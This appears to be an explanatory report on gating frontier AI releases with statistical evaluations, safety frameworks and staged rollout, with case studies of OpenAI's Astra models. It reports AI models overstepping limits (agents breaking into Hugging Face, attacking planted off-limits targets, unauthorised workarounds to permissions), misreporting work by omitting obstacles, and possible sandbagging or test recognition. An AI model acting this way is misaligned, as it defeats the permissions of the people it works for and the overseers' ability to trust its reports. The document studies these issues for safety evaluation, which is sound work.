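# Releasing frontier AI models on statistical evaluations: gates, guarantees and staged rollout

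## What a software release pipeline promises, and why language models strain it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Most are large language models, which take in text, and often images, and write an answer one fragment at a time. Their behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training, rather than from rules written by programmers. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI as "particularly capable general-purpose AI". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also counts specialised models and the agents that developers build on frontier models. Its definition sets no minimum for parameters or computing power, and the boundary moves as technology advances and developers give models new tools and permissions.

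Language model developers release new versions often. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, in about a year, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before each release, the developer must decide whether the model is fit for the public. Much of the evidence comes from evaluations, which are sets of tasks or prompts run on the model and scored to estimate what it can do or how often it misbehaves.

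Software companies have faced a similar decision for decades. They handle it with a release pipeline, a mostly automatic sequence of steps that takes a change from the programmer to the users. AI developers have adopted much of its vocabulary, which brings expectations about how much assurance a passed test gives.

### A software release, step by step

Suppose an online shop charges 5 euros for delivery and waives the fee on orders of 50 euros or more. A programmer changes the code so that heavy parcels cost extra. When she submits the change, a server builds the program from its source code and runs a few hundred automatic tests. One is a unit test, which checks a single small piece of the program. It calls the fee function with a light parcel and an order of 60 euros and compares the result with 0. If the function returns anything other than 0, even 0.01, the test fails.

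The tests form a release gate, a point that a version may pass only if it meets stated conditions. Here, every test must succeed. The shop then sends a small share of its production traffic (requests from real customers), say 1 per cent, to the new version. It compares the two versions before raising the share to 10 per cent and then to all traffic. Engineers call this a canary release. If failed checkouts jump on the new version, the engineers return all customers to the old one, which is called a rollback.

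Google's *Release Engineering* describes the same sequence at industrial scale. Two people who build the same revision of a program on different machines should get identical results, because the build ignores whatever else is installed on those machines. Unit tests run each time someone submits a change, and again on the release branch, since late bug fixes can leave that branch with an untested combination of code that exists nowhere else. The system logs every step, archives a report of all the changes in the release, and gives the finished package a signature and a unique hash that identifies its contents. The speed of the rollout depends on the risk. A large public service may start in one cluster of machines and expand exponentially, while sensitive infrastructure may take several days.

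Engineers who work with a pipeline like this, and managers who sign off on its releases, rely on seven promises:

1. The version that passed the tests is the version that ships.
2. A test gives the same result when someone repeats it.
3. A new version is no worse than the last.
4. Parts that pass on their own also work together.
5. A pass stays valid.
6. A failed check stops the release and leaves a record.
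7. Engineers can undo a bad release.

Some of these promises are backed by specific checks. The hash lets an engineer confirm that the package on the servers is the one that went through the gate. Regression tests, which are old tests rerun after every change, catch a new version that breaks something that used to work. Other promises are closer to assumptions. Hardly anyone writes down that a pass stays valid, because a program that nobody changes will compute the same delivery fee tomorrow as it does today.

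### What a developer releases when it releases a model

Training a model produces checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at particular moments, and the developer picks one as the candidate for release. OpenAI says that to make a ChatGPT update, its engineers start with a base model that has finished its main training and fine-tune it on good answers written by people or earlier models. They then use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The candidate goes through capability and safety evaluations, hands-on use by internal experts, and a trial with a small number of users.

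Before releasing a checkpoint to the public, the developer adds safeguards, which are measures to limit harm from the model in use: refusals learned in training, classifiers (usually smaller models that flag dangerous requests or answers), monitoring, and limits on who gets access. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's safety framework, which provides for a Safeguards Report that sets out the measures against each route to severe harm, how well they work and what risk remains. For its bigger launches, OpenAI also publishes a system card, a developer's report on a model's evaluations, safeguards and remaining risks.

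So there is a candidate, there are tests, and there is a decision to ship. The trouble starts with what a test result means.

### One unit test and one prompt

At each step of an answer, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software running the model usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers.

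Suppose the shop from the example adds a chatbot, and a tester asks it whether a light parcel worth 60 euros ships free. When she runs the old unit test 100 times, she gets 0 every time and learns no more than she did from the first run. When she asks the chatbot 100 times, she might get 97 correct answers in dozens of different wordings, and 3 that mention a 5-euro fee. The result is a rate that varies between sets of runs, and another 100 runs of the same model could easily give 95 correct answers, or 99. A chatbot with a 1% error rate would get through 100 runs without an error more than a third of the time, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$.

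In ordinary software, a single test that used to pass and now fails is a regression. For AI agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, *AgentAssay* (2026) counts only a statistically significant drop in quality as a regression. *CASPER* (2026) adopts an earlier proposal to look for regressions in groups of related prompts, on the grounds that single prompts are too fine a unit and the average over all prompts is too coarse.

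A language model's test results can be hard to interpret. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave 25 coding prompts to seven of Anthropic's Claude models, three to five times each. Some responses to identical prompts passed every check in one run and failed in another. A database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one day passed all its tests, and the version it wrote the next day failed one. The researchers took this as a hint that the provider had silently changed something, but with so few runs, chance could also explain it.

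Turning off random sampling does not always make a language model's output repeatable. Most language models have a setting, the temperature, that controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the likeliest token, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same output. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different completions from 1,000 runs at temperature 0, using an open model from the Qwen family and the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the completions diverged further after that.

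The completions differed because the server added the same numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it was handling together. A computer rounds as it adds, so changing the order can slightly change the sum. A user's answer therefore varied with how busy the server was. After the lab rewrote the relevant routines to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 completions were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change a model's responses. It also reports that in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, a tiny early difference can grow until it affects accuracy.

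A model's output can therefore be made repeatable, but the model runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent. Its method also works at higher temperatures if the user fixes the seed from which the software generates its random numbers. But a fixed seed only repeats one draw, and the shop's customers will get the other draws. A tester who replays her one good answer a thousand times learns nothing more about the 3 in 100.

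A language model's average success rate is steadier than its individual answers. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5's success rate stayed close to 96 per cent across three runs of the same task, although the number of valid results changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements. Three runs are a small sample, but statistical evaluation depends on this kind of stability.

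### Inputs without limits, answers without a key

The fee function takes two numbers, so a tester who tries 49.99 and 50.00, and a light parcel and a heavy one, has covered most of what could go wrong. The chatbot takes any text in any language, along with the whole earlier conversation, and a frontier model has so many users that these inputs vary enormously. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users in spring 2025 and acknowledged that no single default personality could suit all of them.

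Software testers can measure how thoroughly they have tested a program, for example by the share of its lines or branches that the tests run. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026), no accepted equivalent exists for agents, and teams rely on judgments that differ from project to project. Agents also give testers more to cover, because a misread instruction in the first step may not cause a visible failure until dozens of steps later.

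A unit test also needs a right answer to check against. Many uses of a language model have thousands of acceptable answers and no list of them, and whether an answer is acceptable can depend on who asked. Huo and colleagues call correctness in such systems "distributional rather than point-valued". The difficulty of specifying right answers is also why engineers use machine learning. Sculley, Holt and colleagues observed in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that engineers need it in exactly those cases where they cannot write the desired behaviour as program logic.

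Testers can still write down a set of constraints. The *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a fixed set of important test cases whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change. The tests allow the wording to vary but check for new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks of sensitive data and worse scores on bias. Such a suite can catch problems its designers thought of, but it can miss others. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with the user. Yet when OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025, none of its deployment evaluations tracked that behaviour.

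### Changes that spread

That same update shows another way models differ from ordinary code. When the shop's programmer edits the fee function, a colleague can read the edited lines and see roughly what they affect. Retraining adjusts weights that serve many purposes, so an attempt to make a model friendlier may also change how it answers a medical question. Sculley and colleagues called this principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and they had much simpler systems in mind, such as models that make predictions from a handful of input signals.

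OpenAI's update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, but it published no experiment that isolates the cause. OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and started to withdraw the update four days later.

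### Differences of degree and of kind

Conventional software tests can also give inconsistent results. Engineers call a test flaky if it both passes and fails on the same code. Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, found that about 1.5 per cent of all test runs at Google gave a flaky result and almost 16 per cent of tests had some flakiness. When a passing test began to fail, a flaky test was involved about 84 per cent of the time. An average project had around 1,000 tests and needed all of them to pass before a release, so about 15 would fail because of flakiness. Developers sometimes let a real fault through because they mistook it for another false alarm.

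Software engineers don't assume that their tests cover everything. Google's *Canarying Releases* accepts that some defects will reach production, because test environments differ from the live one and the tests probably miss some scenarios. Engineers use gradual rollouts for that reason. Testing a language model raises the same problems of repeatability and coverage, but they are much worse.

The remedies for flaky tests do not carry over easily to language models. Google lets developers mark a test as flaky, and then reports a failure only if the test fails three times in a row. That makes sense when the program is probably fine and the test is unreliable. But if a model gives dangerous instructions in one out of ten answers to some prompt, the same rule would report a failure only once in a thousand times. The model's variation is part of the product, not a nuisance that hides the answer.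 An engineer can work out what an ordinary program should output by reading its code, but nobody can yet read from a model's weights how often it will give the dangerous answer, so someone has to run it and count.

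## How a frontier model release gate is built

Large AI companies use published rules, usually called frontier safety frameworks, to decide what they may do with a model given its failure rate and its scores on capability tests. Twelve companies published a framework after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and new legislation increasingly uses these documents to hold the companies to account. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, finds several recurring parts, including conditions for halting development, evaluations that avoid underestimating the model's abilities, a timetable for those evaluations, and oversight from inside and outside the company.

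### Three questions at one gate

At a frontier model's release gate, a named person or body judges whether the model meets the stated conditions for moving to a specific next stage, which need not be public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sealed-off computing environments, use by the company's own employees, and use by outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

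The gate has to settle three questions. Does the model have a dangerous capability? If it does, are the safeguards good enough? And does the model behave acceptably on its own, when nobody is trying to misuse it? Write $C$ for "the model reaches a dangerous capability", $S$ for "the safeguards suffice" and $B$ for "the model behaves acceptably". The gate should then open when

$$(\text{not } C \ \text{ or } \ S) \ \text{ and } \ B.$$

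Developers can release a model without special protection against weapons use if it is too weak to help anyone build a weapon, and they can release a stronger model with that protection. They should release neither if it deletes users' files when a task gets difficult. The formula is a simplification because developers can only estimate $C$, $S$ and $B$.

Each question needs its own kind of test. To measure capability, testers turn off the model's refusals and try to get the best performance they can from it. To measure safeguards, they turn the safeguards back on and try to defeat them. To learn what the model does without being asked, they give it ordinary tasks, sometimes with a planted temptation or obstacle, and watch how it behaves.

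In practice the questions overlap. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats malicious users and bad behaviour by the model as the two main routes to severe harm, so it handles the model's behaviour partly through safeguards. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

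### From threat model to decision

OpenAI's treatment of biological weapons shows how the steps connect.

A release gate starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause what harm and how. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks a capability closely only if the capability could plausibly lead to such harm, tests can measure it, and the harm would be new compared with what people can do without frontier AI. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research meet these criteria. OpenAI moved political persuasion, which does not meet them, to other policies in 2025.

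OpenAI uses the threat model to set capability thresholds. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the Critical threshold if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human. High capability requires safeguards before release. Critical capability also requires them during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified what safeguards would be enough.

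Testing these thresholds directly would mean helping a novice build a weapon, so testers use substitutes. For one of them, scientists wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, introduced realistic mistakes, and wrote three troubleshooting questions about each. Twelve experts with PhDs answered the questions to provide a baseline. OpenAI set its "indicative threshold", a score at which a model may have reached the capability, at 36.4 per cent, the 80th-percentile expert's score. GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, scored 48.44 per cent, or 63.46 per cent after adjusting for refusals, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

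Testers try to get the model's best performance, a practice known as elicitation. OpenAI's rules call for the strongest settings, the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and organises its work) and a version of the model that almost never refuses. A determined attacker would try to get the same performance by other means.

The scores go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by human experts to get dangerous help from the model.

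If the model has crossed the threshold, staff assess the safeguards. They list the plausible ways the planned release could lead to the harm, match each with a safeguard, decide how to measure the safeguard's effectiveness, and set the level it has to reach. The details depend on the threat model. In biology, OpenAI expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries more about persistent probing than about one bad answer getting past one layer of defence. It relies on refusals, blocked answers and banned accounts to wear such an attacker down.

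These findings form the Safeguards Report. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or call for stronger safeguards or a different kind of release. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Unlike the online shop's code, the model is never released automatically on the basis of a score.

### Ruling a capability in or out

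A rule-in evaluation can show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. Suppose testers ask a model to break into a fully updated web browser. If it succeeds even once, they know it can do so under those conditions. If it fails, it might still have succeeded with a better prompt or another day of computing.

A rule-out evaluation tests a model on a task that is easier than the dangerous one, or a necessary part of it. A model that cannot do that task, even at its best, very probably cannot do the dangerous one either. If the model succeeds, it remains unclear whether it can do the dangerous task, because the harder steps have not been tested.

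In one of the biology tests in the Astra system card, OpenAI gave the model laboratory measurements for about half of 411 variants of a human protein and asked it to predict the rest. This is a narrower problem than designing something new, so OpenAI believes a low score may indicate limited Critical capability. It scored the predictions by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the measurements that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect. Astra scored 0.40, below the indicative threshold of 0.60. OpenAI based that threshold on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and called it preliminary and difficult to set.

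Once models pass a rule-out test easily, it can no longer show that a model lacks the capability in question, and the developer needs a harder test. OpenAI retired two of the tests it had used for the High cyber threshold because models had saturated them, scoring at or near the maximum.

OpenAI treats any single elicitation attempt as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. A lower bound is enough to show that a model has a capability, but ruling one out requires an upper bound. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the testers are also judged to have come close to the model's limit. If a model might underperform on purpose (sandbagging), OpenAI's rules call for either an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or a cautious upper estimate of the true score.

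If that judgement is wrong, the gate lets through a model whose true capability is above the threshold, which is called a false pass. Developers can guard against this by treating a model as dangerous unless they can show that it isn't. This occasionally leads to a false block, in which the gate holds back a model that actually meets the conditions.

### What is written down and what is left to judgement

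The frameworks differ more in terminology than in structure. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. OpenAI says its two reports parallel those in the early 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, sorts models into three risk levels: moderate or lower, high, and critical.

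Meta begins with catastrophic outcomes and describes scenarios that could lead to them. A model is high-risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to one of these scenarios. It is critical if developing it further could itself contribute to a scenario, or if releasing it would uniquely enable one and no safeguard in the planned setting could prevent that. Meta may release either kind of model only after safeguards have reduced its risk to moderate or lower.

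| | OpenAI, version of April 2025 | Meta, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Indicative scores on automated tests; severe harm in deaths and dollars; one Critical threshold for AI research, set at a fivefold speed-up over 2024 | Little; one cyber scenario concerns flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find |
| Left to judgement | Whether the evidence as a whole shows that a model has crossed a threshold; whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | What counts as a substantial contribution; which evaluations to run; whether the remaining risk is moderate |
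| Who decides | The Safety Advisory Group recommends, leadership decides, a board committee oversees | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk set the risk level; release needs the Chief AI Officer's approval; the board oversees |
| Room for exceptions | Weaker safeguards if a rival has released a comparable model without similar protection | At the critical level, protection of the weights only as far as is feasible and "commercially practicable" |

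OpenAI can use its exception only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done, finds that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announces the change publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The rationale is that if a dangerous model is already available without safeguards, strict limits on a second one prevent little extra harm. But each developer could cite another's weaker safeguards to justify relaxing its own, and OpenAI says it added the last condition to avoid such a race to the bottom.

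In ordinary cases too, the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose, among other factors, when it decides whether safeguards suffice. Only the formal exception requires a public announcement.

Judgement has advantages over a fixed pass mark. The tests are substitutes for the real danger, and a benchmark score can be too high because the model saw similar problems in training, as OpenAI suspected of one of Astra's cyber results. Experts who look at all the evidence can discount such a score. But the people making the judgement are employed by a company that wants to sell the model, and an outsider cannot repeat their reasoning the way one could recompute a score. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of the general direction of the misuse safeguards but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

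OpenAI also publishes the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit California's AI transparency law and the European Union's code of practice. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for how the company manages the most serious risks.

### GPT-6 Astra: past the threshold and released

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Under the framework, a model gets there by meeting either of two conditions:

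- With tools, it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human intervention. Such flaws are called zero-days, because the software's makers have had no time to fix them.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

A hardened system is one whose makers have added extra defences against attack.

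The process began when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this on 7 August 2026, citing test results and expert assessments from the previous few days. The finding was preliminary, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), but OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements without waiting for a final finding.

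The evidence that Astra had the capability came largely from experts. OpenAI's security staff had Astra work on widely used, hardened software, including a browser and an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer. They gave Astra a goal, the source code and common research tools, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. The experts could supervise for safety and check results, but not offer ideas or steer the research.

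After 29 hours Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, which is meant to contain malicious web pages. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra needed less than 12 hours to find new flaws in the operating system and turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

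Irregular, an outside security company, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular and OpenAI's staff may have meant different things by "hardened", but readers of the system card cannot check this because OpenAI withheld the product names and configurations to protect systems that might still be vulnerable.

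OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that Astra meets the threshold, in terms that match the zero-day condition. It takes judgement to extend the published examples to "many" critical systems, and to count the browser attack as unaided when the experts had asked for a second attempt. Both judgements lean towards caution, since a Critical rating brings stricter requirements.

The harder decision was whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI tested Astra on a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of them, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one in twelve still got through. The comparison may overstate the improvement. The system card says the attacks in its fixed collections of jailbreak prompts were designed to defeat earlier models, so those models are expected to score lower. It adds that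 scores on such prompts do not represent ordinary use.

Besides refusals, OpenAI uses classifiers that look for cyber abuse, a stricter refusal policy for accounts it considers risky, and monitoring that can stop a model's unauthorised actions. At first, it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Astra also had to pass alignment evaluations before employees could use it widely. In one set of tests with planted temptations, it made no attempt to break into surrounding systems. On 1 September OpenAI said it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release", and it began the release two days later.

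The announcement reports the 91.5 per cent rate but not the minimum rate that would have been acceptable. The framework requires a target for each safeguard, so OpenAI may have had one internally, but outside readers cannot check whether the word "sufficiently" is justified.

The rules were also out of date by OpenAI's own standard. In April 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and it left the safeguard standard for that level to be specified later. A rewrite was under way by 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But in late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still described the April 2025 version. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that also met the Critical threshold.

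### GPT-6.1 Astra: held back for its behaviour

In late September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned update to its flagship. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, and that it also fell short in how it reported its work to the user. Both reasons concern the model's own conduct rather than a dangerous capability or a failed defence against attackers.

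Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", by which Jain meant giving up too easily when a task hits an obstacle. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a sales report, but the agent lacks permission to open one of the files. It could stop and ask, or look for another way to get the data. Training that rewards finished work favours the second response, and some workarounds will be unauthorised. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Beaumont also reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

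Neither report gives a failure rate or the passing threshold, so people outside the company can't use the decision to predict whether the next model will pass. The decision does show that OpenAI was willing to hold back a model with an improvement its customers would notice, while competing hard for them.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did pass and was released on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the earlier update as scrapped. The new model's system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This fault is close to one of the two that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may still be better than the withheld model here,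 but OpenAI's public statements about GPT-6.1 Astra gave no figures to compare. Either way, the bar for behaviour evidently allows a new model to be somewhat worse than its released predecessor on a particular measure.

### The argument for release

A developer that sends a model through a gate like this relies on four premises:

1. The tests drew out the model's abilities. What the testers got from it is close to the most that a determined user could get.
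2. The thresholds mark the danger. A model below them adds little to the risk of severe harm, and a model above them needs the safeguards that the framework requires.
3. The developer tested the safeguards hard enough. They would hold against the attackers in the threat model and against harmful actions by the model itself.
4. The tested system is the one the developer ships, with the same weights, tools, settings and safeguards.

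If all four are true, either the model lacks the dangerous capability or the safeguards keep the risk of severe harm acceptably low, so the developer may release it.

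## What a passing score shows

All four premises rest on test scores, and every score comes from a limited number of runs. A model that does well may be good or just lucky. The developer cannot tell which, but can calculate how often luck alone would produce the same score.

In a made-up example of a gate, a developer wants to release an agent only if it deletes users' files without permission in less than 1 per cent of tasks. Testers give the agent 200 independent tasks, and it passes if it fails at most twice.

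### Two failures in 200 runs

Suppose the agent has the same probability $p$ of failing in every run. The number of failures in $n$ runs then follows the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses:

$$P(k \text{ failures}) = \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Here $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$ is the probability of one particular sequence with $k$ failures, and $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of such sequences. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has no failures in 200 runs 13.4 per cent of the time, one failure 27.1 per cent of the time and two failures 27.2 per cent of the time, so it passes about 68 per cent of the time.

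An agent that fails in 0.5 per cent of tasks meets the developer's condition, and it passes about 92 per cent of the time. In the other 8 per cent the gate produces a false block. An agent at 3 per cent should not get through, but about 6 per cent of the time it does, which is a false pass. The developer can move the limit, with these effects on the chance of passing:

| Failures allowed in 200 runs | True rate 0.5% | True rate 1% | True rate 2% | True rate 3% |
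|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 13% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 74% | 40% | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 92% | 68% | 24% | 6% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 95% | 63% | 28% |

A limit of zero stops nearly every agent at 3 per cent, but it also holds back almost two-thirds of the good ones. A limit of four releases nearly all the good agents but also lets through many of those at 3 per cent. The best limit depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A developer would accept many delayed releases to avoid one false pass when testing for help with weapons, but not when testing for clumsy formatting.

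More runs reduce both errors. With 1,000 runs and a limit of 10, still 1 per cent, an agent at 0.5 per cent passes about 99 per cent of the time. An agent at 2 per cent passes about 1 per cent of the time, down from 24 per cent.

How much a pass shows also depends on the proportion of good agents among those tested. Suppose 100 agents are tested, half with a failure rate of 0.5 per cent (good) and half with a rate of 3 per cent (bad). About 46 good agents and 3 bad ones pass, so 6 per cent of the released agents are bad. If only 10 of the 100 are good, about 9 good and 5 bad agents pass the same gate, and more than a third of the released agents are bad.

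### How bad the model could still be

Testers see only the score, and have to reason back to the true rate. Two failures in 200 runs give an estimate of 1 per cent. The usual measure of how far off such an estimate may be is the standard error. For a failure rate $\hat p$ measured over $n$ runs, it is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n},$$

which is 0.7 percentage points here. The usual 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so it runs from −0.4 to 2.4 per cent. No agent can have a negative failure rate, so the method has broken down.

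The usual 95 per cent interval relies on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Two failures are too few for that, even in 10,000 runs, and the interval extends below zero. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 small evaluations of models whose true success rates they knew. With 100 questions, the usual intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time. They drew the true rates evenly from the whole range between 0 and 1, but a gate for serious failures deals with rates close to 0, where the bell curve fits worst.

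A gate needs an upper confidence bound instead, which is the highest failure rate still compatible with the result. Testers find it by raising $p$ in the binomial formula until two or fewer failures would happen only 5 per cent of the time, which occurs at 3.1 per cent. A pass with two failures therefore shows, at 95 per cent confidence, that the agent fails in less than 3.1 per cent of tasks, but the developer wanted to show less than 1 per cent.

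Statisticians call this the Clopper-Pearson method. Bowyer and colleagues prefer either the Wilson interval, which is an approximation, or a Bayesian interval, which starts from an assumption about the likely rates and updates it with the results. They object that Clopper-Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. The extra width is easier to accept in a safety gate, because it leads to false blocks rather than false passes.

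The "95 per cent" means that if testers used this method repeatedly, the bound would lie above the true rate at least 95 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that this particular agent's true rate is below 3.1 per cent, which would also depend on how common good and bad agents are among those tested.

### No failures at all

The usual formula does worst when no run fails, which is the result developers most want. In that case $\hat p$ and the standard error are both 0, so the interval shrinks to a single point. If we took that interval literally, 20 runs without a failure would prove that the agent never fails.

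The binomial formula gives a sensible answer. An agent with failure rate $p$ gets through $n$ runs without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and therefore

$$p \approx 3/n.$$

By the rule of three, if a model completes n runs without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. After 300 clean runs, a developer can claim a failure rate below 1 per cent. To claim a rate below one in 100,000, it needs about 300,000 clean runs. At 99 per cent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. Passing the made-up gate could not have established the failure rate the developer wanted, because even 200 clean runs leave an upper bound of 1.5 per cent.

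Two recent papers use zero-failure results to judge single outputs of a language model, a smaller decision than releasing the model itself. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (İşcan, 2026) tests a program that checks plans for setting up sensors on machines, some of which come from a small language model. The program released 83 plans, none of them wrong, which gives an upper bound of 3.5 per cent on the error rate. This is below the 5 per cent limit that İşcan set before building the test. One wrong plan later turned up among 146 released outside the benchmark, a rate of about 0.7 per cent, which is well within the bound.

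Dixon, Nortier and Noguer i Alonso (2026) report in *Finding Icebergs in Language-Model Workflows* that their release check let through none of 660 unsafe cases when used with the model Qwen3-8B. The rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 0.45 per cent on the true rate. With GPT-OSS-20B, the check let through 8 of 660, or 1.2 per cent, so a bound for one system is not reliable for another.

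### Astra and the planted targets

OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-6 Astra included a clean result on a test it developed after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model proves success by capturing a hidden "flag", and planted a second flag in the surrounding test infrastructure, which the model was not supposed to attack. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went for these off-limits targets in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. The system card gives Sol's figure as 55.4 per cent at its highest reasoning effort.

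OpenAI does not state the number of runs in the text of the announcement or in the system card's description of the test. It does report that Astra "arguably attempted" to contact other agents in 0.2 per cent of cases on the same test. That implies at least 400 cases, because a single case out of fewer would round to a higher percentage. If the clean result covers the same runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.75 per cent or lower on Astra's true rate. But the 0.2 per cent may include runs at other settings. If the clean result came from only 50 runs, the true rate could be almost 6 per cent.

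Even a very small test could show that Astra goes for the targets much less often than Sol under the same conditions. If Astra went for them as often as Sol did, the chance of ten clean runs in a row would be about 3 in 10,000. It is harder to show that Astra does it rarely enough for a model with Critical cyber capability. OpenAI would have to name an acceptable rate and run enough tests to get the upper bound on Astra's rate below it.

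OpenAI warns that the zero result does not show that Astra would stay within every boundary in real use, because the test covers two planted services and unusually difficult tasks. Astra may also have recognised some runs as tests, and more runs would not correct for that.

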